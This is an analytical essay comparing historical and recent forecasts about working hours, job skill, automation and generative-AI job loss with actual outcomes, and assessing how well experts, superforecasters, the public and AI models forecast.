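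Keynes distinguished needs that people feel whatever their neighbours have, such as the need for food, from needs they feel only because they want to be ahead of their neighbours. He admitted that the desire to be ahead might have no limit, but thought economies would soon be able to meet the other needs. He assumed no major wars and no large increase in population.

Keynes suggested a fifteen-hour week as a way to share out what work was left, though people often quote the essay as predicting that everyone would work those hours by 2030. He thought people would want some work long after they had stopped needing it, and that such a week "may put off the problem" of how to fill their free time "for a great while". Still, the suggestion makes sense only if he expected very little work to be necessary.

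Keynes was right about income. Income per person in Britain is now more than four times its 1930 level, despite a world war that his forecast had assumed would not happen. But he was badly wrong about hours, as British workers, including part-timers, still average about 32 a week.

Keynes had better reasons for his mistaken forecast of working hours than it now appears. Mokyr and his co-authors point out that the working week in US manufacturing fell from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930. At that rate, it would have reached about 25 hours by 2015, but it was actually about 41. A forecast of no change from 1930 would have been wrong by roughly ten hours, compared with sixteen for the trend, and would also have been more accurate than Keynes's forecast.

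Over the longer term, the average worker's hours in the rich Western economies did fall, from about 2,950 a year in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998. But the economists Valerie Ramey and Neville Francis estimated that Americans of prime working age did about as much paid work per person in the mid-2000s as in 1900, because men's hours fell while more women took paid jobs.

Keynes also expected the rich to be the first to face the problem of what to do with their leisure. But in the United States, people who hadn't finished high school gained almost ten hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003, while college graduates gained less than one. Some of the less educated group's extra leisure was probably unwelcome, since less educated people are more likely to be out of work.

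### The leisure forecasts of the 1960s

Many articles about failed predictions mention testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in 1967 that by 1985 Americans could work 22 hours a week, work 27 weeks a year or retire at 38. These figures go back to the economists Juanita Kreps and Joseph Spengler, who wrote a study for the National Commission in 1966. They calculated what would be possible if Americans took all future productivity growth as time off and none as higher income per person.

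Americans took most of the gain as income, so the condition behind the figures was not met and they can't count as a failed forecast. In 1985 the average week for non-managerial workers in private firms was about 35 hours. Kreps and Spengler had shown that the economy could support a much shorter week, not that workers would choose it or employers would offer it.

Kahn and Wiener's 1967 book *The Year 2000* described how a very rich, leisure-oriented society might look, with people working 1,100 hours a year in four-day weeks of 7.5-hour days, with thirteen weeks of holiday. In *The American Challenge*, the French journalist Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber then predicted that Americans would have much the same schedule within thirty years. Americans worked about 1,800 hours a year in 2000.

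Popular journalism generally dropped the conditions. *Time* reported in 1966 that by 2000 machines would produce so much that everyone in the United States would in effect be independently wealthy. In 1967 the broadcaster Walter Cronkite told viewers that a government report he did not name projected a 30-hour week and month-long holidays by 2000. The average week in 2000 was about 34 hours, but part-time jobs pulled that average down, and full-time workers still typically worked 40 hours or more.

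The public seems to have shared this expectation, since 73% of Canadians in the 1971 survey thought computers would bring more leisure. Both groups were right that machines would make shorter hours economically possible. They misjudged how people and employers would use the gains, which engineers had no special knowledge of.

### Deskilling or a skilled service economy

In the 1970s, two American writers made opposite predictions about how much skill jobs would require. Daniel Bell, the sociologist who had sat on the National Commission, argued in *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973) that most people would work in services, and that professional and technical workers would become the leading group. Harry Braverman, a metalworker turned publisher, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers would use machines to strip most jobs of skill, in offices as well as factories.

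Braverman expected a small group of planners to keep the skilled work and a large mass of people to be left with the rest. He based this prediction on wages. Suppose a craftsman earns $40 an hour, but only one hour in four of his work requires a craftsman's skill. If the employer pays other people $15 an hour for the simple parts, four hours of work cost $85 instead of $160. Employers therefore have a reason to divide jobs even when the machines don't require it.

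Employment grew at both ends of the pay scale, a pattern economists call job polarization. David Autor, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated that four groups of middle-skill jobs (sales, office work, skilled manual trades and machine operation) made up 60% of US employment in 1979 and 46% in 2012. The share of managerial, professional and technical jobs rose, as did the share of low-paid jobs such as cleaning, care and food service. Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons found a similar pattern in sixteen European countries between 1993 and 2010.

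| Group of occupations, Western Europe | Change in share of hours worked, 1993–2010 |
|---|---|
| Highest-paid | +5.6 percentage points |
| Middle | −9.3 percentage points |
| Lowest-paid | +3.6 percentage points |

Bell's forecast was better than Braverman's, because well-paid jobs grew more than badly paid ones and the professional class expanded as he expected. But Bell gave too little attention to low-paid service work, such as serving meals, which Braverman correctly predicted would grow. Braverman was less accurate about offices, where many routine jobs disappeared instead of becoming simpler, although call centres came close to what he described.

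Braverman's larger claim is harder to test because job titles don't show how much skill a job takes. Workers' own accounts are mixed. *Automation in Everyday Life* (Smith and Anderson, 2017), a Pew Research Center survey, found that 64% of US workers with degrees said technology had made their work more interesting, compared with 38% of those with no education beyond high school. This suggests technology improved the better jobs more often than the others, but it doesn't show that most work had become less skilled.

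Most economists recognised polarization only in the early 2000s. The usual view in the 1990s was that computers raised demand for educated workers and lowered it for everyone else, which did not explain why the number of cleaners and care workers grew. In 2003 Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane offered a better explanation. Computers followed explicit rules, so they were good at bookkeeping and repetitive assembly, which tend to be middle-paid. They were bad at well-paid work such as managing people and at low-paid work such as cleaning untidy rooms. Goos and Manning described the resulting pattern in Britain at about the same time and named it polarization.

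A few people had predicted something like it. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that by 1985 machines would have taken over much routine factory and clerical work, and that a larger share of people would work in face-to-face service jobs. He did not say what those jobs would pay. In 1983 the journalist Robert Kuttner warned in *The Atlantic* that the new economy would have good jobs and bad jobs with few in between. Neal Rosenthal of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics replied in 1985 that neither recent data nor the Bureau's projections showed a shrinking middle. Rosenthal was probably right about the data he had, since the pattern is much clearer in the 1990s than in the 1980s, but Kuttner better predicted what came next.

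Polarization may have been temporary. In 2025 David Deming, Christopher Ong and Lawrence Summers reported that low-paid jobs in the United States had stopped growing as a share of employment, while well-paid jobs kept growing. If they are right, the United States fits Bell's forecast better than it did in 2000.

### What the public expected

In its 2017 survey, the Pew Research Center also asked 4,135 US adults what would happen if robots and computers could do many human jobs. Of these, 76% expected inequality to become much worse, and 75% thought the economy would not create many new, better-paying jobs. In a survey published in 2019, Pew asked similar questions about a future in which machines did most of the work. Again, 76% expected more inequality, and 66% doubted that many better-paying jobs would follow.

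These forecasts can't be scored yet because they describe what would happen if machines did most human work, which they don't yet do. The nearest thing to a test is the 2019 survey's question about the past. 48% of adults thought automation had mostly hurt American workers, and 22% thought it had mostly helped.

Inequality had certainly risen. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every household has the same income and 1 if one household has all of it, rose from about 0.40 in 1980 to about 0.48 in the late 2010s. Median weekly pay for full-time workers, after inflation, grew by less than 10% between 1979 and 2019, while output per hour roughly doubled. Since then the Gini coefficient has hardly changed, and pay has risen faster for low earners than for high earners. Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew estimated that about a third of the increase in the gap between high and low wages since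 1980 disappeared in the years after the pandemic. They attributed this mainly to competition for workers, so it is weak evidence about the effects of automation.

Economists disagree about how much of the earlier rise in wage inequality technology caused. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimate that automation accounts for 50% to 70% of the change in relative wages between groups of US workers from 1980 to 2016. Others give more weight to weaker unions, a lower real minimum wage, imports from China or slow growth in the number of graduates. Acemoglu and Johnson, who favour the technological explanation, accept that the debate is not settled.

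In 2014, 43% of the University of Chicago's panel of economists agreed that automation was a central reason for stagnant median wages, and 28% disagreed. The question's wording differs too much from Pew's to rank the two groups, but their answers lean the same way. The public's view of automation was therefore much closer to the economists' on pay than on unemployment.

Pew's respondents may have been expressing general pessimism rather than a view about automation, and the 2019 survey offers some support for this. Asked about 2050 without any mention of robots, 49% expected the average worker to have less job security and only 14% expected more, while 41% expected worse benefits and 22% better ones. In the same survey, 73% expected the gap between rich and poor to grow by 2050. That is only three points below the figure for a future in which machines do most of the work, so mentioning machines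 seems to have changed people's answers very little.

However, people were optimistic about some effects of technology. In 2017, 75% expected driverless cars to help elderly and disabled people live more independently, and 70% thought robot carers would ease the burden on families. More people expected driverless cars to reduce road deaths and injuries than to increase them. Their pessimism was mostly about work and who would gain from it. This may reflect what they had seen happen to wages since 1980 more than their expectations of robots.

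## What workers expected for their own jobs

Workers may know things about their own jobs that economists don't, such as whether their firm has just lost its largest customer. Their forecasts about those jobs are also the easiest lay forecasts about work to check, because researchers have asked some workers for the percentage chance that they will lose their job by a certain date, then interviewed them again after that date. But these follow-up studies cover job loss from any cause. Researchers have not re-interviewed respondents to the main surveys about machines and jobs, so checking those forecasts requires other data.

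### Job loss from any cause

Stephens (2003), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, found that older Americans' survey estimates of their chance of losing their job predicted who later lost one, even after allowing for age and other personal characteristics. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, used more years of the same survey, with 26,640 answers from workers over 50 and their spouses. The answers still predicted job loss after he also allowed for industry, occupation, pay and years in the job. Workers therefore knew something about their own risk that a score for their whole occupation would not capture.

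Workers were much worse at judging the size of the risk. Those in Hendren's study put their chance of losing their job within a year at 15.7% on average, but only 3.1% lost it. *Fears and realisations of employment insecurity* (Dickerson and Green, 2009) found that German and Australian workers overestimated the risk about twofold. However, a comparison of two US surveys in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) suggests that workers underestimated it.

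| Workers | Period ahead | Average stated chance | Share who lost their job |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, mostly over 50, 1992–2013 | One year | 15.7% | 3.1% |
| Germany, 1999–2005 | Two years | 21.4% | 9.7% |
| Australia, 2001–07 | One year | 10.1% | 4.9% |
| US, 2024 | One year | 13% | 16% |

The 13% comes from a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey and the 16% from a separate government survey, so they describe different people and may define job loss differently. Hendren left out anyone who quit or retired. By contrast, about 1.1% of employed Americans become unemployed each month, which would be roughly 13% a year, but that includes temporary layoffs and people who resigned. A definition this broad would explain the high figure. The studies that followed the same people are more reliable, and in all of them workers were too pessimistic.

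Hendren's averages imply that people who later lost their jobs had put the chance at about 35%, compared with 15% for those who kept them, so workers could partly tell risky jobs from safe ones. The averages also imply a Brier score of roughly 0.10, where lower is better. A forecast of 0% for every worker would have scored 0.03. The workers did much worse than that because so many people who kept their jobs had given high numbers.

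Part of the excess is probably due to workers' difficulty with percentages. If a worker's true chance is 3%, a careless answer can be far too high but at most three points too low. In Australia, 5.3% of answers were impossible, because the chances of being dismissed and of leaving voluntarily added up to more than 100%. Dickerson and Green also considered whether workers had quit before their employer could dismiss them, or had lost their jobs later than they predicted, but neither explained much of the excess. Only another 1.9% of the Australians lost their jobs in the second year, and those who had been most worried were no more likely to be among them.

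Workers who were certain they would lose or keep their jobs predicted poorly. Of the Germans who put their chance of losing their job within two years at 100%, 42% lost it, as did 5.9% of those who put it at zero. Karahan, Moore and Pilossoph reported in 2019 on the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, that 38% of Americans who lost their jobs had, less than a year earlier, put the chance below 10%.

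Workers were too optimistic about what would happen after they lost a job. Dickerson and Green looked at Germans who had said it would be easy to find a job as good as their current one and who then lost that job. A year later, fewer than half had work that paid at least 90% as much. *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, also found that unemployed people underestimate how long they will be out of work, although workers overestimate their chance of losing a job, especially in downturns.

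Hendren also estimated that workers get about 80% of the information about a coming job loss in the final year before it happens, and another 10% in the year before that. This is a reason to doubt workers' forecasts for five or ten years ahead, because they have little private knowledge about events that far off.

### Losing a job to machines

In 1967 Eva Mueller surveyed a cross-section of the US labour force about new machinery at work, including its effects on income, promotions, steadiness of employment and unemployment (Mueller 1976, *Technological Advance in an Expanding Economy, 1967*). Mueller was interested in what machines had already done to people, so the survey contains no forecasts to check against outcomes. Fifty years later pollsters were asking workers for predictions, but they seldom checked what later happened to those workers.

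In the spring of 2017, Gallup interviewed more than 1,100 US workers. It asked a random half how likely technology was to eliminate their job within five years, and asked the other half the same question about the next twenty years. Albany CEO's *One in Four US Workers Say Technology Will Eliminate Job* (2017) reports the results.

| Period asked about | Very likely | Somewhat likely | Not too likely | Not at all likely |
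|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 4% | 9% | 25% | 62% |
| Twenty years | 8% | 18% | 27% | 45% |

The five years ended in 2022. If "likely" means a chance above 50%, at least half of the 13% who chose it should have lost their jobs to technology, or about 6.5% of all workers. Hendren reports that employers fired or laid off about 2.8% of American household heads a year for any reason, or at most 14% over five years. Technology would have had to cause almost half of these dismissals. The 2.8% leaves out people whose employer closed, and the pandemic cost many more people their jobs in 2020, but neither makes it plausible that technology caused so many job losses. Most of the 13% were probably wrong, at least about the date, and most of the 87% were right. The 87% needed no special insight, since a forecast that no worker would lose a job to technology would have been about as accurate as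 the workers' own answers.

Five percent of graduates thought their jobs were likely to be eliminated within five years, compared with 16% of non-graduates. Over twenty years, the two groups' expectations did not differ significantly. AI has since made its fastest progress in desk work, so graduates may have been right not to feel safer than non-graduates over the longer period, but that period does not end until 2037.

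One survey appears to show far more displacement than these figures allow. The sociologist Eric Dahlin asked nearly 2,000 people whether their employer had ever replaced their job with a robot, and about 14% said yes, according to *Robots are taking over jobs, but not at the rate you might*, Brigham Young University's summary of his 2022 study. If that were true of all American workers, robots would have replaced about 21 million people. The country had a little over 300,000 industrial robots, so each would have replaced about 70 people, compared with the 3.3 jobs per robot that Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated for earlier decades.

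The 14% figure is better evidence that people had seen automation at work than that they had lost a job to it. Respondents may have counted self-checkout machines or software as robots, or said yes because a machine had taken over one of their tasks. Some who said they had been replaced presumably still worked for the same employer.

Dahlin also concluded that people exaggerate what robots have done. They may well do so, but the comparison behind this conclusion does not measure by how much, because it uses two different shares. Respondents estimated what percentage of employees had an employer that had replaced jobs with robots. Those who reported being replaced estimated 47%, and everyone else estimated 29%. These estimates are about three times and twice the 14% who reported being replaced. But if a company with 1,000 staff replaces ten of them with robots, all 1,000 have such an employer,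 although only 1% lost their jobs. The 29% estimate could therefore be accurate even if robots had replaced far fewer than 14% of workers.

In August 2017, 57% of 1,038 US adults thought it unlikely that automation would replace them or anyone in their household at work within ten years, according to Rugaber (2017), in *AP-NORC poll*. The ten-year period does not end until August 2027. A household with more than one earner faces a larger risk than a single worker does. If two earners each have a 10% chance of losing their jobs, and the chances are independent, there is a 19% chance that at least one will.

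Golin and Rauh (2023), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, asked 4,284 members of the US labour force how likely they were to lose their job, or not find one, because of automation, robots and AI within ten years. The average answer was 35%, and almost 40% of respondents gave a figure above 50%. Workers in food preparation and transport gave nearly 50% on average, and those in education and protective services less than 25%. Among the top tenth of earners, people under 40 gave nearly 50% and older people less than 30%.

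A 35% chance over ten years is about 4% a year, more than the 2.8% of workers whom employers used to dismiss each year for all reasons combined. Workers overestimated ordinary job loss, so the 35% is probably too high as well, unless AI replaces people much faster in the rest of the period. However, the question also covered failing to find a job, which can happen to people whom no machine has replaced.

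### Generative AI

Hartley and colleagues asked 25,146 people in the United States what they expected from generative AI, in six survey waves between December 2024 and March 2026. About 7,500 of them used generative AI at work. On average, workers put their chance of losing their job to it within two years at 20%. The average was 25% among users and 18% among non-users.

Most people gave estimates below the average, because a minority gave very high ones, including the 10% of users who put the chance above 50%. Fifty-three percent of non-users and 40% of users put the chance below 5%.

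The 20% also depends on who got the question. The first wave did not include it, and the next four included it only for people who used generative AI at work. Non-users first got it in March 2026, after the survey had screened out anyone who had never heard of generative AI. So the figure for all workers comes from a single month and leaves out the people least likely to have worried about the subject.

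Within the same broad occupation, workers gave answers 3.2 points higher for each extra ten hours a week they used AI. Among users whose fear was above the median, 17% used AI for programming and 34% for writing. Among less fearful users, the shares were 13% and 49%. Hartley and colleagues think workers become more afraid when they watch AI do a central part of their job, and less so when it only helps them draft. That is plausible, but the survey cannot rule out the reverse. A programmer who already expects cuts may use AI more to keep up, and an employer planning cuts may push everyone to use it.

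Hartley and colleagues tested whether the fears were coming true by comparing occupations before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used an exposure score to predict how many workers in each occupation would adopt AI. If AI were destroying jobs, occupations with high predicted adoption should have done worse than others after the release.

| For ten points more predicted adoption | Best estimate | Largest harm the data allow |
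|---|---|---|
| Job postings | 2.7% fewer | About 8% fewer |
| Workers who become unemployed each month | 0.14 points more | About 0.37 points more |

Neither estimate differs significantly from zero. Hartley and colleagues conclude that the fears "are not borne out" and that they can rule out anything close to large-scale displacement. The second claim is too strong for the layoff figures. An extra 0.37 points a month adds up to almost nine points over two years. The best estimate is much smaller, and the true effect may be zero, but the data do not rule out serious harm in the most exposed occupations. The method would also miss any harm AI did equally to all occupations.

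When the test used a score from Anthropic instead of the usual one, predicted adoption ten points higher was associated with an 11% fall in postings, a statistically significant effect. Hartley and colleagues give this result less weight because the Anthropic score relies on how people actually use AI, and firms that are already cutting costs may use more of it. That is reasonable, and the layoff results were not statistically significant with either score. But some other studies report losses among young workers in exposed occupations, so the question remains open.

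The larger problem is that the data end before the forecast periods do. The data on postings stop in February 2025 and those on layoffs in November 2025, but non-users made their forecasts in March 2026, for the period up to March 2028. Even the earliest forecasts from users, made in early 2025, can't be checked until 2027. A forecast could still be right even if earlier data show no trend to support it, and Hartley and colleagues accept that workers may be correctly predicting losses that have not yet happened.

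Dixon's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?* reports that about 3% of 1,250 employed Americans surveyed in the summer of 2026 said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. The survey left out people without jobs, who are the most likely to have been replaced. But unemployment was 4.1% at the time, so even if half of all unemployed people had lost their last job to AI, the total would rise only to about 5%, or less than 1.5% a year. For the 20% forecast to come true, AI would have to replace workers about seven times as fast.

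AI agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could in 2023, so a sharp rise in job losses is possible. But workers' past answers are a reason to discount their predictions heavily. They gave a 13% chance of losing their job for any reason within one year, and then a 20% chance of losing it to a single cause within two. Their answers also seem to depend less on the deadline than they should. In Gallup's 2017 poll, the share of workers who thought their job was likely to be eliminated only doubled when the period was four times as long.

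### Fears for other people's jobs

Workers expect AI to hurt other people more than themselves. In a 2026 Ipsos survey reported in Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), two-thirds of US workers thought AI would make work worse by eliminating jobs and putting more pressure on workers. Asked about their own jobs, 10% of those earning under $50,000 expected AI to replace them, compared with 5% of high earners. The figure was 12% for Black workers and 4% for white workers. In the 2017 AP-NORC poll, most people felt that their own households were safe, but three-quarters saw at least some likelihood that automation would replace many retail workers.

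These low figures are consistent with the 20% average in Hartley and colleagues' survey, because a worker who sees a 20% chance of being replaced will usually say no when a pollster asks whether AI will replace them. About one in ten AI users put the chance above 50%, close to the share that expected replacement in the Ipsos survey.

Arithmetic explains some of the gap. Suppose a worker has 20 colleagues, and each of the 21 has an independent 2% chance of losing their job to AI. There is then a 33% chance that at least one colleague will lose a job, so the worker can reasonably worry about job losses in the office without worrying much about their own job. The same reasoning applies to job losses across the country.

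People also know how hard their own work is but may underestimate how hard other jobs are, as the readers in Walsh's survey perhaps did with engineering. News reports add to the effect because they describe layoffs at other companies much more often than at the reader's own. Golin and Rauh cite an experiment by Ladreit in which information about automation across the economy changed how much risk people saw in general, but not in their own occupations.

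Another common explanation is wishful thinking. Dickerson and Green point out that smokers underestimate their risk of lung cancer and drivers their risk of an accident. Workers could be making the same mistake about automation, but the evidence on ordinary job loss makes this less likely, since workers overestimated their own risk of it. If they also overestimate their own risk from automation, the gap exists because they overestimate the risk to others even more.

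In March 2026, Hartley and colleagues asked workers a question that could help to settle this: how likely was it that at least one of their coworkers would lose a job to generative AI within two years? If researchers ask the same people in 2028 what happened to them and their coworkers, they could score the workers' forecasts for their own jobs and for their coworkers', as long as they allow for the number of coworkers each person has.

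## Tests that scored experts and lay people on the same questions

Nobody has run a long-term contest that scored economists, technologists and the public on identical questions about technology and jobs. The 2026 survey in which economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public answered the same questions may become one, but its long-range forecasts can't be checked for years. The closest evidence comes from contests about politics and technology, and from surveys about unemployment over the next year.

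### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports a total of about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. On a typical question, as Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, participants divided ten points among three outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher. Giving these outcomes two, five and three points meant assigning them probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%.

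Participants answered questions inside and outside their own fields, so Tetlock could compare specialists with other professionals. The specialists struggled to do better than the other professionals, and they also had trouble beating simple rules based on past frequencies when they predicted changes of leader, policy or economic indicators. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject the conclusion many people drew from this, that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

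In Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, the closest thing to a lay group was some Berkeley undergraduates, who did horribly, according to Collins. Collins also repeats the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock asked only hard questions with a few plausible answers, and that experts would have looked better compared with random guessing if he had also asked easy ones, such as whether the economy would grow by a million per cent.

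The study suggests that an informed outsider may forecast about as well as a specialist, but not that just anyone can. It included economic questions, but most forecasts covered five years or less, and none of the main results concerned machines.

In a small side project, Tetlock asked participants in 1988 and 1997 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The last forecasts came due in 2022. On the nuclear questions, specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other participants. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference too small to show which group did better.

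The groups were tiny, with four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Still, the contrast between proliferation and borders makes sense. Building a bomb takes years and particular equipment, so someone who knows the steps can tell which countries are far from completing them, whereas borders depend more on wars and political bargains. In forecasts about jobs, specialist knowledge may similarly help more with how soon factories can install a machine than with total employment in 25 years.

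### Sackman's review of Delphi surveys

Harold Sackman reviewed about 150 Delphi studies for RAND, which had invented the Delphi survey and used it for its 1964 forecasts of automation. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), he reported considerable evidence that the results from lay people and experts were "indistinguishable in many cases". He wanted governments and companies to stop using the method until somebody had validated it.

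Experts and lay people can give the same answer and both be wrong. Sackman's review can't show that lay people forecast well because, as he complained, Delphi studies did not tie their questions to outcomes that anyone could check. Vague questions may also explain some of the similarity between the two groups' answers, because they give experts little chance to use what they know. Sackman had not seen all of the several hundred studies that existed, and he described his conclusion that most Delphi results were unreliable as "suggested, but not proven".

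Experts and lay people don't always agree about machines. In Walsh's 2017 survey, which was not a Delphi survey, AI experts and readers of a news site gave median dates 22 years apart for when computers could do most professions. Sackman's finding is a good reason to ask what an expert panel knows that other people don't, but it doesn't show that the panel knows nothing more than they do.

### Superforecasters and the public on ForecastBench

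The outcomes of more recent tests are known. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is a continuing contest between AI systems and people. It gave 200 questions to 500 members of the public, recruited online, and to 39 superforecasters. Some questions came from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the rest from regularly updated data, such as the number of protests in Niger or US economic statistics. The table shows Brier scores for each group's median forecast, with the data questions covering periods of a week to six months.

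| Source of questions | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.118 | 0.153 |
| Markets and forecasting sites | 0.074 | 0.089 |
| Average of the two | 0.096 | 0.121 |

Both groups easily beat the score of 0.25 that comes from always answering 50%. A forecaster would match the superforecasters' 0.096 by always giving a 69% chance to the outcome that then happened, and the public's 0.121 by giving it 65%. A well-calibrated forecaster who is 89% sure of every answer, and so right 89% of the time, scores about 0.098, while one who is 86% sure scores about 0.120. By this comparison, the gap between the groups amounts to about three more correct answers in every hundred.

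This difference is real but not huge, and the public's median was the more accurate on 22% of questions. The conditions also differed. Members of the public had about an hour for 20 questions, while superforecasters had nine days and could read each other's reasoning from halfway through. But the public's median drew on about 49 people per question and the superforecasters' on about eight, which should have helped the public. When market questions had no outcome yet, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts against the site's latest crowd forecast.

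The superforecasters' lead shows that some people forecast better than others on subjects they have not specialised in. It can't show whether economists would beat the public, because superforecasters are by definition people with a good forecasting record.

AI systems have since overtaken the public. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found that the public's median forecast ranked second in the first results, behind the superforecasters, but had dropped to 22nd by October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were roughly level with superforecasters by July 2026. The superforecasters last answered in 2024, so this comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for newer questions.

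### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is more relevant to technology. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear weapons, and asked them 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had reached their deadlines. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the groups.

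Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate when the specialists answered questions in their own fields. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant, which would put them at about the third percentile. Part of the gap may come from effort, since the tournament rewarded accuracy and gave participants months to discuss the questions. The gap is still the clearest evidence that lay people do worse on questions about technology.

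Individual forecasters in both expert groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other a continuation of the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Everyone also badly underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened.

| What AI did | Superforecasters | Specialists |
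|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Specialists rated these outcomes two and a half times as likely as superforecasters did, but on average they still thought each was unlikely. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one test than to four.

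Specialists may also have done better on AI simply because they were more optimistic about the technologies they worked on. They expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but their forecasts were more accurate only on AI. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

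Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists were more pessimistic about AI's long-run dangers, and that four months of argument did not change either side's views much. Accuracy on the questions that have come due had almost no correlation with people's views about long-run risk, so it doesn't help to choose between the two sides. If the same is true of employment, a good record of predicting next year's AI test results is little help in deciding whose forecast for 2050 to believe.

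One of the questions due in 2030 is about labour force participation in OECD countries. The result will allow a first scored comparison between these specialists' employment forecasts and those of superforecasters.

### Households and professionals on next year's unemployment

Surveys about unemployment test predictions about jobs, though not about technology. Each month the University of Michigan asks roughly 500 Americans whether unemployment will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next twelve months. Tortorice (2011), in *Unemployment Expectations and the Business Cycle*, studied the answers from 1978 to 2010. On average, 36% expected unemployment to rise and 16% expected it to fall.

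Households did worst when the economy turned. In the first months of a recovery, when unemployment was falling, between a third and a half of them expected it to rise. Fewer had expected a rise at the start of the recession, when unemployment was rising. Even a formula using only past unemployment rates got the direction right on average. Professional forecasters, whose predictions the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia collects, did not make these mistakes.

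Tortorice's best explanation for the errors was that many people expect recent trends to continue. If unemployment has risen from 6% to 9%, they expect it to keep rising, whereas a professional knows that it usually falls once a recession ends. General education made little difference. A college graduate was only about 3.5 percentage points less likely to make an error than someone who had left school after sixth grade. The professionals' advantage therefore probably comes from studying past recessions rather than from being well educated.

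Dua and Smyth (1993), in *Survey Evidence on Excessive Public Pessimism About the Future Behavior of Unemployment*, had already reached a similar conclusion about the Michigan answers. But Curtin, in *Unemployment Expectations*, found that changes in households' answers between 1961 and 2000 helped to predict unemployment, even after allowing for its past movements. When the balance of people expecting more unemployment rose by ten percentage points, the unemployment rate later rose by about a quarter of a point. He thinks households use private information, which could include things they see at work before statisticians do.

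Curtin found no sign that people extrapolate, which conflicts with Tortorice's explanation. Curtin looked at changes from one quarter to the next, while Tortorice looked at changes over a year.

Blanchflower and Bryson, in *Economics of walking about and predicting unemployment in the USA*, also consider consumers' fears useful for predicting unemployment. In earlier work on the 2008 recession, they found that surveys of expectations seemed to give better warning than the Sahm Rule, which compares average unemployment over the latest three months with its low point in the previous year.

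These results fit together if households' answers are consistently too high but a sudden rise in them still reflects a real increase. Similarly, workers overestimated the risk to their own jobs but could partly tell risky jobs from safe ones. A sudden rise in workers' fear of AI may therefore deserve attention even if the average figure is much too high.

The professionals' advantage may not extend to forecasts of technology's effects on jobs. They have many recessions to learn from, but very few technologies that changed most kinds of work.

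### What good forecasters do differently

The best evidence on what makes forecasters accurate comes from a tournament that a research agency of the US intelligence services ran from 2011 to 2015. Most questions were about political events between a month and a year ahead, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, and randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions to measure what improved accuracy.

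Tetlock and colleagues report that training people to avoid common errors improved accuracy by about 10%, as did having them work in teams or prediction markets. Better ways of combining forecasts added another 35% over a simple average. The project also put the top 2% of forecasters each year into elite teams. These superforecasters kept their lead the following year, so it can't have been mainly due to luck.

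Part of the training was to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Suppose the question is whether an occupation will lose at least a quarter of its jobs in ten years. About 15% of US occupations shrank at that pace between 1999 and 2018, so 15% is a sensible starting point. A forecaster who starts from an impressive software demonstration may say 80% without asking how often such demonstrations have led to job losses.

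The forecaster should then revise the estimate as news arrives. Suppose job advertisements in the occupation fall sharply, and such falls are three times as common in occupations about to shrink that much as in others. The odds triple from 15:85 to 45:85, which raises the probability from 15% to about 35%. People in the tournament both overreacted and underreacted to news, but underreacting was the bigger problem.

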